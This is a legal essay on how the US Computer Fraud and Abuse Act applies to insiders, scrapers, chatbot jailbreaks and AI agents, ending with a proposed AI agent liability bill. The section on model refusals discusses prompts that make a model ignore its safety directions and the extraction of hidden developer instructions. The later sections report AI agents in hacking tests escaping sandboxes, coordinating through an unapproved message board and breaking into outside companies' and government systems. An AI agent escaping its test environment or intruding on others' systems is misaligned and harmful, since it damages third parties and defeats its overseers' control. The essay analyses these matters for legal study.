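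In *United States v. Valle* (2015), Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, had used a restricted police database to look up a woman he had discussed kidnapping in online chats. He had no official reason for the search, and department rules allowed searches only for official business, as the Social Security Administration's rules did in Rodriguez's case. The Second Circuit found both readings of the Act plausible and reversed Valle's computer conviction under the rule of lenity. Rodriguez had received a year in prison for very similar conduct.

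The narrow reading lets Valle escape this charge, and it also leaves a practical problem. "Use client records only for work" looks like a limit on use, but an employer's lawyer could quickly reword it as "do not open client records except for work," which looks like a limit on access.

### Kerr's code-based test

In *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003), Orin Kerr, a law professor who had worked on computer crime at the Justice Department, had already proposed a way to avoid that problem. He distinguished regulation by code, such as programming a computer to refuse anyone without a password, from regulation by contract, in which the owner lets people in on condition that they follow her rules. Kerr argued that courts should find access "without authorization" only when someone gets around a restriction in the code.

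A person might gain unauthorized access by posing as another user, as with a stolen password, or by exploiting a flaw in a program. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread through flaws in email and other software.

Kerr based the distinction partly on how criminal law treats consent obtained by deception. Traditionally, a victim has not consented if she was deceived about what was being done to her, but her consent often stands if she was deceived only about why. Someone who logs in as another person deceives the owner about who is being let in, so the owner has not consented. A user who breaks a promise to follow the rules still got in with the owner's consent. Kerr also warned that the contract approach would cover so much ordinary behaviour that it might be unconstitutional, which is close to what Judge Wu decided in Lori Drew's case six years later.

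After *Nosal*, Kerr wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that Kozinski had essentially adopted the argument he had made in two articles and as part of Drew's defence. Kozinski did reach the outcome Kerr had argued for, but it is less clear that he adopted Kerr's test. He described hacking as "the circumvention of technological access barriers" but did not hold that every restriction on access must be technical. Suppose an employer tells a worker in writing never to open the customer lists but leaves the file unlocked. Opening it would not be an offence under Kerr's test, but it might be under Kozinski's holding.

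Kerr's approach gives people clearer warning than the others, because someone who uses a stolen password knows what he is doing. But it gives no protection against insiders with wide access, and it requires defining what counts as a barrier. AT&T's check for iPad browsers, which Auernheimer's partner evaded, could reasonably be considered a barrier or not.

### The client list in different cities

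The employee who copied the client list bypassed no technical barrier, so she would not be liable under Kerr's test. The table shows whether she would probably have been liable elsewhere at the end of 2020 if her employer had no written rule, or had one of two common written rules.

| Where she works | No written rule | "Do not disclose client lists" | "Open client records only for company business" |
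|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago (Seventh Circuit) | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Boston (First Circuit) | Probably no violation | Probably a violation | Probably a violation |
| Dallas (Fifth Circuit) | Unclear | Violation if she knew she was furthering a crime; otherwise unclear | Violation if she knew she was furthering a crime; otherwise unclear |
| Miami (Eleventh Circuit) | Probably no violation | Unclear | Violation |
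| New York, Richmond, Detroit or San Francisco (Second, Fourth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits) | No violation | No violation | No violation |

A company with offices in Chicago and Detroit could have accused an employee in one city of a federal offence under the Act, but would have had no case under it against a colleague who did the same thing in the other.

In Miami, the wording of the employer's rule mattered more. A ban on disclosure limits what she may do with the list once she has it, while *Rodriguez* concerned a rule about obtaining information. The employer could have made her liable to prosecution by changing one sentence in the handbook, without changing her password, her duties or the files she could open.

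Almost any appeals court would have found a violation if the company had barred her from the client list and she had reached it with a colleague's password. Both the narrow theory and Kerr's test would cover that conduct.

### Why the disagreement lasted

Judge Coffin wrote in 2001 that Congress had perhaps assumed the words "without authorization" would speak for themselves, but that their meaning had proved elusive. Judge Ikuta consulted a dictionary, which defined authorization as permission granted by an authority. That definition helps with an outsider who has no permission at all, but it doesn't settle whether permission comes with conditions, which is what the courts disagreed about.

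Civil suits made the disagreement worse. *Explorica*, *Citrin*, *Brekka*, *WEC Carolina* and *Royal Truck* were all disputes between businesses and people who had left them. Some reached the appeals courts before trial. In *Explorica*, Coffin was reviewing a preliminary injunction, and in *Citrin*, Posner had to assume that everything in the complaint was true. Both were interpreting a criminal statute without a prosecutor who would have to defend the same reading in other cases. In a later criminal appeal, Owen relied partly on Coffin's decision, despite her doubts about punishing conduct like Gormley's.

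Courts did not always read the statute broadly in civil cases. In *Brekka*, Ikuta applied the rule of lenity because her interpretation would also govern prosecutions. Much depended on whom the judges had in mind. Kozinski complained that the other circuits had looked only at the culpable defendants before them and ignored millions of ordinary computer users. Silverman complained that Kozinski had focused on ordinary users and ignored the defendant before him. Kozinski's method seems safer for a statute that applies to nearly everyone with a computer, since a court that interprets it in a stalker's case also decides what it means for his colleagues.

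Congress could have settled the dispute, but when it amended the Act in 2008, two years after *Citrin*, it left the disputed definition unchanged. Kozinski invited Congress to use clearer language if it wanted to punish the misuse of information. Aaron's Law failed, as did the rival proposals to broaden the Act, and the Supreme Court did not agree to hear a case on the question until 2020.

### Who writes the definition

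Because Congress had not defined authorization, judges who looked to written terms took its meaning from whatever document the case involved. In *Explorica* this was an employee's confidentiality agreement, and in *Rodriguez* it was an agency's rules for its staff. The drafters were presumably trying to protect business secrets or personal records, and they had no reason to ask whether each sentence would make a fair criminal law.

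Private rules do have one advantage, which Boudin identified in *Zefer*. People learn more from a clear notice on a website than from a judge's later view of what the owner could reasonably have expected. A legislature can therefore use private rules if it decides which ones count. It can specify whether a written rule is enough or the owner must also lock the file, whether limits on purpose matter, and how an owner withdraws permission. It can also define "unauthorized" access more narrowly for prosecutions than for lawsuits, so that an employer can recover its losses without making breaches of its handbook crimes. A legislature that penalised "unauthorized" use of an AI model would have to make the same decisions.

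## Van Buren and the questions it left open

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and complained to the sheriff's office that Van Buren was trying to "shake him down". To see how far Van Buren would go for money, the FBI had Albo offer him about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in the state's police database. Albo said the plate belonged to a woman he had met at a strip club, and that he wanted to be sure she was not an undercover officer. Van Buren logged in from his patrol car with his own valid credentials, found the entry the FBI had created, and told Albo he had information to share.

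Van Buren's training had covered the department's ban on using the database for personal reasons. Prosecutors told the jury that breaking this policy also violated the CFAA. The jury convicted him of a felony under § 1030(a)(2), and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Eleventh Circuit had already upheld Roberto Rodriguez's conviction on the same theory, and it upheld Van Buren's too. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed 6–3.

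### The majority's argument

Both sides agreed that Van Buren had permission to use the database and had obtained information from it. They disagreed about whether he was "entitled so to obtain" the licence plate record. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, read "so" as referring to the only way of obtaining information that the definition had already mentioned, which was using a computer that one has permission to access. Van Buren was therefore liable only if he had no right to get the record through that computer at all.

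Barrett illustrated this with two folders. An employee who has access to Folder Y does not violate the Act by taking information from it, even for a forbidden purpose, but she does violate it by taking information from Folder X if she has no access to that folder. The government's reading would have made it lawful for her to take information from Folder Y in the morning to prepare for a meeting, but unlawful to take the same information in the afternoon to write a job application to a competitor. Barrett objected that this reading let the word "so" in the Act bring in limits from any source, including a private agreement. The government replied that only explicit limits would count, but it could not find that condition in the Act.

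The government also argued that the word "so" added nothing under Barrett's reading. She answered that, without it, someone who downloaded personnel files he was not allowed to open on his computer could claim he was entitled to the information because he could have requested paper copies.

In everyday English, Van Buren had clearly exceeded his authorized access. Barrett accepted that the government "might have a point" if the phrase had stood alone. But Congress had defined it, and courts must follow an express definition even when it differs from ordinary usage. She added that in computing, "access" has long meant entering a system or a part of one, such as a file or folder, so exceeding authorized access naturally means entering a part that is off limits. The statutory definition decided the case, and Van Buren might well have lost without it.

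Barrett also relied on the structure of § 1030(a)(2), which covers outsiders who enter a computer "without authorization" and insiders who exceed their access. She thought the same kind of test should apply to both. Under her gates-up-or-down test, a person "either can or cannot access a computer system", or an area within it, whatever the motive. The government applied such a test to outsiders but made an insider's liability depend on his purpose. It did not explain why Congress would forbid accessing information, but not the computer itself, for the wrong reason.

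She also relied on the definitions of "damage" and "loss", which set out what a victim can sue for. In her view, they concern technological harms that hackers cause, such as corrupted files, and Van Buren's search caused none. This is probably her weakest argument, because loss also includes the cost of responding to an offence, and a police department spends money investigating an officer who misuses its records.

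Congress had removed the word "purposes" from the 1984 text, and Barrett presumed that the removal was meant to change the law. The committee's report gives two accounts of the amendment, so it supports her presumption less firmly than she suggested.

### Everyday computer use and prosecutors' promises

Barrett warned that the government's reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", from reading the news at work to embellishing a dating profile. Judge Kozinski had made the same point in *Nosal* and applied the rule of lenity. Barrett did not apply it because she thought the text and structure were already clear, and she saw the consequences as confirming her reading.

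The government replied that it had historically prosecuted only serious conduct. Barrett doubted this and pointed to the government's 2014 charging policy, under which prosecution "may not be warranted", but was not ruled out, if someone had only broken a contract or a website's terms. In an earlier case, Justice Department testimony had indicated that prosecutors could bring charges over breaches that caused trivial harm. The Act's intent requirement would not protect people who check sports scores at work, since they do so intentionally.

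Her last objection was that an employer's choice of words would decide who was a criminal. The government conceded that the Act did not cover later misuse of information. An officer who sold a record would therefore be a criminal if his department had banned private use of the database, but perhaps not if it had banned private use of the information.

### Justice Thomas's dissent

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, argued that the majority had explained "so" and neglected "entitled". People are usually entitled to do things only in certain circumstances. An employee who may pull the alarm in a fire may not pull it to delay a meeting. A car rental worker may look up a car's location if it has been stolen, but not to stalk his ex-girlfriend. Thomas argued that Van Buren was entitled to licence plate records only when he had a police reason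 to look for them, and that without one he had no right to obtain them by any means, including the computer.

Property law supports this view of permission. If a landowner lets a neighbour draw water for himself, the neighbour trespasses when he comes to collect it for somebody else. Likewise, permission to repair a celebrity's computer does not allow a technician to copy and leak her photographs. Thomas agreed that older laws had dealt badly with computer crime, but he blamed their requirements that someone physically enter a place or deprive an owner of property. Congress could remove those requirements and still treat permission as conditional. Barrett replied that courts should import common-law principles only when Congress uses common-law terms.

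Thomas also argued that whether a gate is up or down can depend on the circumstances. A defence worker may normally log in to his laptop from anywhere, but his employer might tell him not to do so in a country with unsafe networks. If he logs in there anyway, Thomas would say the gate was down. Barrett had asked why Congress would need two clauses. Thomas answered that an officer might log in for legitimate work at the start of his shift and sell searches hours later. Only the clause against exceeding access would cover him, because his login was proper.

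His most damaging examples concern information that a person may obtain in some circumstances but not others. A credit card worker who is never allowed to see customers' purchases violates the Act if he looks up his ex-wife's. If his employer lets him see purchases when an account shows signs of fraud, the same search does not violate the Act. The Act also forbids exceeding authorized access to obtain nuclear weapons data that could help a foreign country. A scientist who may open the blueprints for his work would not commit that offence if he opened them to help an unfriendly government build a bomb. Other secrecy laws would probably apply to him, but it is hard to believe that Congress meant to exclude him from this offence.

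Thomas also disagreed with the majority about the Act's history. He argued that when Congress replaced "purposes" with the more general "not entitled", it could have kept limits on purpose and added limits on time and manner. Similarly, if a city changes a sign from "no unleashed dogs" to "no dogs", unleashed dogs are still forbidden.

Justice Thomas's dissent was less persuasive about ordinary users. He suggested that someone might lack the necessary intent if his employer tolerated what he did, and that checking sports scores on a distant server might not count as obtaining information "in the computer". But he offered these limits only as possibilities, and workers could not rely on them until a court adopted one. He also thought judges should not narrow a statute because it covers too much, and noted that federal law makes it a crime to take a grain of sand from the National Mall. The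 majority's reading excuses some corrupt insiders, but his would have left most office workers dependent on prosecutors choosing not to charge them.

### Footnote 8

In footnote 8, the Court declined to decide whether only technology can close a gate under the gates test or whether courts should also consider "limits contained in contracts or policies". It could leave this open because everyone agreed that Van Buren was allowed to retrieve licence plate records.

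The security expert Bruce Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found the footnote confusing because the ruling seemed to him to answer that question. The ruling did answer part of it. After *Van Buren*, a rule that allows access for some purposes and forbids it for others does not make access unauthorized under the CFAA, even if a contract states the rule clearly. The Court did not decide whether a flat ban does when no technical barrier enforces it, such as a handbook's rule that sales staff may never open an unlocked payroll folder.

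The table applies both possible answers to some hard cases.

| Case | If only technology can close a gate | If a written rule can also close one |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital clerk may open a file for billing and opens it out of curiosity | No violation | No violation |
| An employee opens an unlocked folder that the handbook says never to open | No violation | Probably a violation |
| A worker plays solitaire although the employer bans all use of the games folder | No violation | Probably a violation |
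| A 13-year-old joins a website whose terms set a minimum age of 14 | Probably no violation | Possibly a violation |
| A company keeps using a password-protected website, through its customers' accounts, after the owner writes to forbid it | Unclear | Probably a violation |
| A former employee logs in with a colleague's password | Violation | Violation |

Thomas used the solitaire case to argue that the majority's test punishes trivial conduct while excusing serious misuse. His criticism works only if a written ban is enough to make access unauthorized. The case of the 13-year-old shows how treating such a ban as enough could bring back the problem in Lori Drew's prosecution. A website could present almost any condition as a rule about who may enter, and people who broke it would again risk prosecution.

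Parts of the opinion support a purely technological test. In footnote 9, Barrett connected the gates test to the Act's ban on trafficking in passwords, which concerns authentication, or checking whether a user's credentials let him in. Her objection to making liability depend on how private policies are drafted also applies to a handbook's flat ban. But she did not adopt the code-based limit that Orin Kerr had urged, even though she cited his work five times, as the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reported. Kerr wrote on Lawfare, a legal website, that he was "a bit bummed" by the lack of a clear answer. Ohm was less worried, because he thought the Court's reasoning pointed towards a narrow reading of its gate metaphor.

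Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, suggested a compromise under which contracts and policies might bind insiders, while outsiders, who have not agreed to anything, would face liability only for crossing a technological barrier. The footnote does not draw that distinction, and the compromise fits badly with an earlier case in which an outsider lost because it ignored a letter.

### Permission withdrawn by letter

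Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. If a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power used their Facebook account to create an event, photo or status promoting the offer. More than 60,000 emails went out through Facebook's system.

Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter on December 1 and blocked its internet address. Power switched addresses and carried on. Its chief executive wrote that the company should prepare for Facebook to block it and should turn the dispute into "a national battle that gets us huge attention". In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), better known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, Judge Susan Graber wrote for the Ninth Circuit that Power had violated the CFAA, but only after it received the letter. Until then,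 it could reasonably have believed that its users' consent was enough.

Graber compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The friend can let him open the box, but the bank can still keep him out of the building. Power likewise needed permission from both Facebook's users and Facebook. Amazon's suit against Perplexity over an AI shopping agent again raises the question of whether a user's consent is enough after a website objects.

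The letter mattered more than the technical block. Graber wrote that merely bypassing an IP address block would not be a violation, because a user might not notice the block or might think a housemate had caused it. She also held that breaking a website's terms of use, "without more", was not enough. Relying on a letter gives people better notice than the terms-of-service theory did, since few ordinary users receive a personal letter telling them to stay away. But a website could write terms that automatically revoke a user's permission after any breach. Graber saw that this would make her two rules conflict and left the problem for another case.

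*Van Buren* did not overrule this decision, and the two are compatible if a letter can revoke authorization. It is less clear what Facebook could recover now. Facebook's staff had spent more than $5,000 worth of time investigating and responding to Power, which the Ninth Circuit accepted as a loss. According to a later update to Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016), Facebook eventually won almost $80,000, including the costs of trying to block Power and negotiating with it, and a permanent injunction, which the Ninth Circuit affirmed in January 2019. A defendant could now argue that such costs are not the "technological harms" that Barrett described. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) reports that some courts have used her remarks to cut off civil claims. Plaintiffs can answer that the definition of loss expressly covers response costs.

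### Public pages

The data company hiQ copied information from public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of employees' skills and likelihood of leaving. Its clients included eBay and Capital One. In 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter and took technical steps to block its bots. LinkedIn did this within a month of its chief executive announcing plans for a somewhat similar product. hiQ sued to stop LinkedIn from blocking it, and LinkedIn argued that the CFAA made further copying illegal.

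In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit distinguished three kinds of computer: those open to everyone, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. It thought the gates test applied only where the owner generally required permission. A public web page has "no gates to lift or lower in the first place". LinkedIn had banned hiQ from pages open to everyone else, and ordinary speakers would not describe hiQ as lacking "authorization" to view them.

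The court found support in the Act's early history. A 1984 House report compared the offence to "breaking and entering", and the first version of the Act covered only computers that were closed to the public. The court also applied the rule of lenity. *Power Ventures* was different because Facebook protected its users' data with usernames and passwords. The two cases suggest that a letter can revoke someone's access to a system that requires permission, but not to a public page.

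This was a ruling on a preliminary injunction, so hiQ only had to raise serious questions about the CFAA, and the court did not finally decide them. The panel did not settle what counts as a permission requirement besides a username and password. *Once Again, LinkedIn Can't Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, assumed that a test to screen out bots would not be enough but noted that the opinion was not explicit. It is just as unclear whether the check for iPad browsers in Auernheimer's case would count, since it did not verify who the visitor was.

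The ruling left website owners other remedies. The court mentioned claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property). A narrower CFAA therefore does not make all scraping lawful, but it moves many disputes to areas of law where the defendant does not risk prison for the same conduct and a court can ask what harm the scraping caused.

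### Is a model's refusal a gate?

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests, and a user with a valid account gets it to answer them anyway. Inputs that make a model behave against its developer's intentions are called "prompt injections." Whether what the user did is hacking under the CFAA depends on questions that *Van Buren* left open.

In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) see a "reasonable case" that prompting a language model to ignore its safety directions violates the Act, even when the user is testing the system's security in good faith. They also think courts could read the Act more narrowly, because language models are unlike the computers Congress had in mind. Ido Kilovaty, a law professor, argues more firmly on Lawfare that bypassing a code-based restriction in this way is access without authorization.

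The case for liability starts with a model's refusal, which happens inside the computer and, unlike a usage policy, stops many users from getting what they asked for. Kerr's code-based test treats exploiting a flaw in a program as a form of unauthorized access, and a user who tricks a model arguably exploits such a flaw.

But an AI model is hard to compare to a locked folder. Albert and colleagues identify how to define the "areas" within an AI system as a central issue. The user in the example is allowed to send messages to the model and receive answers. If he gets a forbidden answer about chemistry, the model generates it from patterns it learned in training, and there may be no stored file that he was barred from opening. The same model would have answered his other questions, so it is hard to say that he entered a different part of the system.

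A chatbot also rarely verifies who is asking before it refuses a request. It responds to the subject of the request and often to its apparent purpose. It might tell a nurse which dose of a medicine is dangerous but refuse someone who says he wants to poison his uncle. If that person then lies and says he is a nurse, he has evaded a limit based on purpose, which is the kind of limit *Van Buren* held irrelevant. It would be strange for such a limit to count when a developer trains it into a model but not when an employer writes it in a handbook.

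A model may also refuse a question and then answer it after the user innocently rephrases it. The gates test assumes a person either can or cannot enter, and can usually tell which. A user who sees one refusal may not know whether the developer has forbidden the subject, the model misinterpreted the question, or the wording was unclear. The Act's intent requirement might protect that user, but a researcher who deliberately sought the answer could not rely on it.

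The case for liability is much stronger when the user obtains stored information that the system was supposed to keep from him. Albert and colleagues explain that a chatbot often includes a filter that screens requests before they reach the model, and instructions from the developer that users cannot see. Those instructions are stored on the computer and the user has no permission to read them, which makes them more like Folder X. The resemblance is even closer if a company connects the chatbot to its customer database and the user extracts another customer's records. A court could find a violation there without deciding that every refusal is a gate. By contrast, someone who downloads an open model and removes its refusals on his own computer has not entered anyone else's system, though he may have broken the model's licence.

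Other parts of the Act do not depend on this question. One provision covers a person who knowingly sends a command and intentionally damages a computer without authorization. An input that disabled a chatbot could fall under it even if the sender was allowed to use the chatbot. Albert and colleagues also consider a First Amendment defence, since many prompts are ordinary English sentences. That defence seems more plausible for someone who gets a model to produce offensive text than for someone who steals medical records.

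Companies have already called this kind of conduct hacking. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that violated its terms of use. OpenAI said this in its defense and was not suing under the CFAA. After *Van Buren*, a breach of terms would not be enough for such a suit, and OpenAI would have to show that the prompts had opened something closed to the newspaper. Lemley and Henderson (2024) wrote in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that they knew of no model creator that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, though they expected attempts.

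A broad reading might not stop many attackers either. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney, Schneier and colleagues, 2020), written before the Supreme Court ruled, argued that ordinary users do not read terms of service and that a clause in a policy is unlikely to deter sophisticated attackers. It also argued that a broad CFAA would at most help companies recover losses afterwards, and that they could already use other legal claims to do so.

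A legislature could settle most of this by writing separate provisions for stored data and dangerous answers. The first could make it an offence to bypass a safeguard to take stored information that belongs to the developer or to other users. The second could deal with dangerous answers based on what the person intended to do with them. If the legislature simply banned "circumventing a model's safeguards", courts would have to decide whether a refusal is a safeguard, whether rephrasing a question circumvents it, and whether the reason for asking matters.

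## Who is liable when an AI agent breaks in

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. He wanted to show how weak the network's security was without slowing anything down, so the program checked whether each computer already had a copy. An administrator could have kept the program out by having the computer answer with a false "yes", so Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the program would check the same computer. Copies piled up, and computers crashed at universities and military sites.

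Prosecutors charged Morris under the CFAA's damage offence, which then covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld his conviction. It held that the intent requirement applied only to the access, and Morris had meant his program to get into computers where he had no account. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

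*Morris* is probably the closest precedent for an AI agent that does more than its maker expected. Under that decision, someone who sets out to break into a computer is responsible for damage he did not foresee. But the court had no reason to consider a program that broke in although its author never wanted it to. When an AI agent breaks in, a court has to decide who accessed the computer and what that person or company intended.

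### Who "accesses" the website

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can carry out tasks such as finding a product on Amazon. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, when a user gives the assistant a task, it takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and return instructions about where to go next. The firm says the user's browser then sends the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly.

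Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to have Comet's assistant identify itself with a "user-agent string", a line of text that shows a website what software is visiting. This would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, and a district court granted a preliminary injunction the following March.

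The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on August 4, 2026, finding that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was the person using the tool. The court therefore did not need to decide whether a user's consent is enough after a website objects, the question left over from *Power Ventures*. In that case, the same court had concentrated on authorization and assumed that Power accessed Facebook's servers.

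The court also invoked the rule of lenity. It thought Amazon's theory went too far beyond the Act's anti-hacking purpose and could "expose users themselves to criminal liability" for browsing with an AI assistant. But the holding could create the same risk. If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, then her authorization is what matters, and Amazon has said that it does not want the assistant in its store. Eric Goldman raises this problem in his comments on McCarthy's blog post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The court responded only in a footnote, where it said that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. Under *Power Ventures*, breaking those terms would not by itself violate the CFAA, so the customer should face a contract claim at worst. Contract claims can still be expensive. After hiQ won its CFAA argument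 against LinkedIn, it lost on contract and agreed to a judgment that included $500,000 in damages.

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It limited its holding to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and to the way this assistant dealt with Amazon. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Ropes & Gray warns developers that a different design might produce a different result.

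The ruling on Perplexity's Comet browser puts a lot of weight on which machine sends the request. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, it might become the one accessing Amazon, even though the customer would type the same instruction and get the same product. *Morris* suggests that this cannot be the whole test, because Morris was responsible even when infected computers passed his worm on to computers that his own machine never contacted. A better distinction between the cases is that Comet's customer chose to visit Amazon, while the owners of the infected computers did not choose to spread the worm. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users, and fears inconsistent rulings and high defence costs.

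### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI companies reported intrusions that no customer had asked for. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) summarises the companies' accounts. In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. It ran the test in a sandbox (an isolated environment) connected to the outside only through third-party software that relayed traffic. On July 9 the models found a flaw in this software and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and described about 17,000 actions taken with little or no human direction.

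OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that the agents were its own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through a message board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests. It found that its Claude models had entered the production systems of three outside organizations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake that left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Meta reported a similar mistake by Irregular, an outside company that tests its models, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

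Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that companies also disclosed that their models had hacked government websites. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Senator Josh Hawley mentioned attacks on the Commerce and Education Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government, according to 葉's Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026).

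The person who accessed the computers is easier to identify in these cases. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI was using it, with no customer in between, and the definition of "whoever" that the Ninth Circuit quoted includes corporations. The mental state is harder to establish.

### Is the CFAA now too narrow?

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI. The result, he said, would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes him and concludes that the CFAA, which critics have long called too broad, is too narrow in this case.

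Ohm's substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds an employee with intentions of his own, which the real case lacks. Federal courts can attribute an employee's guilty mind to his company and hold it criminally responsible for what he does in the course of his job, if he acts at least partly for the company's benefit. A tool has no guilty mind to attribute, so prosecutors would have to find the intent in a person at OpenAI. Ohm himself told the hearing that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws in some cases.

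Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". The department requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have asked an agent to attack an outside company, and Anthropic's account implies that its staff thought the tests were not connected to the internet.

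Cohen and colleagues are more willing to see a violation. They point to § 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to give hacking tasks to a highly capable model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside left in place. But recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional, as it was for Morris.

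Another case that Cohen and colleagues cite has the same limit. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car, but Porsche had meant to access the car. OpenAI apparently meant its agents to attack test systems it had permission to attack. That intention was lawful, and a court can't treat it as unlawful just because the agents reached other systems.

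Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, argues that only the first company could say it did not know its models might break in. After several incidents, he told Johnson, another one would be "at a minimum knowing". This is hard to dispute as a description of what AI companies now know. But the CFAA has required more than knowledge since 1986, when Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally". A company that runs a test knowing that agents sometimes escape has accepted a risk, which is different from intending to break into Hugging Face.

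Kajunju's argument is much stronger if staff see that an agent is inside someone else's system and leave it running, because they would then be like an intruder who enters by accident and decides to stay.

In June, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order can't change what prosecutors must prove. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. This intent requirement gave almost no protection to the office worker who checked sports scores, because she meant to open the page, but it gives an AI company strong protection for a far more damaging intrusion that no human intended.

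Victims may still have other remedies. Ohm told the hearing that state tort law could apply, and that the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices. But many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A civil claim under the CFAA requires a violation of the Act and can't be based on negligent software design.

### What the AI Agent Accountability Act would punish

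Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It would amend the CFAA to make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. Reports differed on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote only that they planned to. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announce".

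Press summaries describe two new offences, and the bill itself may define terms that the summaries leave open. The table follows 葉's account.

| | § 1030(a)(2) today | Operator offence | Developer offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone | The operator of an AI agent | The developer of an AI agent |
| Conduct | Accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information | Operating an agent that causes damage or loss by hacking | Failing to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking |
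| Mental state | Intended the access | Knew that the agent would "recklessly" cause the damage or loss | Knew or should have known that the agent could hack |

The operator offence leaves unclear whether the agent or the operator must be reckless. If it is the agent, a jury would have to find a state of mind in software. If the operator must know that a break-in will happen, few people would be liable, because hardly anyone has that certainty about an agent. The most sensible reading is that the operator must consciously ignore a serious risk. Hawley described the bill that way before announcing it, when he said that users would be liable for "reckless deployment", in Roll Call's words. If that is the aim, the bill should say that the operator must have disregarded a substantial risk of unauthorized access.

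Hawley also spoke of "reckless design" by AI companies, but the developer offence in 葉's summary sets a lower bar, "should have known". Recklessness means seeing a risk and ignoring it. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which also covers a person who never noticed the risk but ought to have. Murphy says that executives could go to prison. Imprisoning people for carelessness would be a large change to a statute whose drafters once thought "knowingly" too harsh.

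It is also easy to prove that the developer "should have known." The phrase applies to the agent's ability to hack, and a model that is good at writing software can usually find flaws in it. Leading companies test for this ability, so they know about it. As in Lori Drew's case, a mental element that nearly everyone satisfies does little to narrow the law. But it usefully prevents a developer from escaping liability by refusing to test its models.

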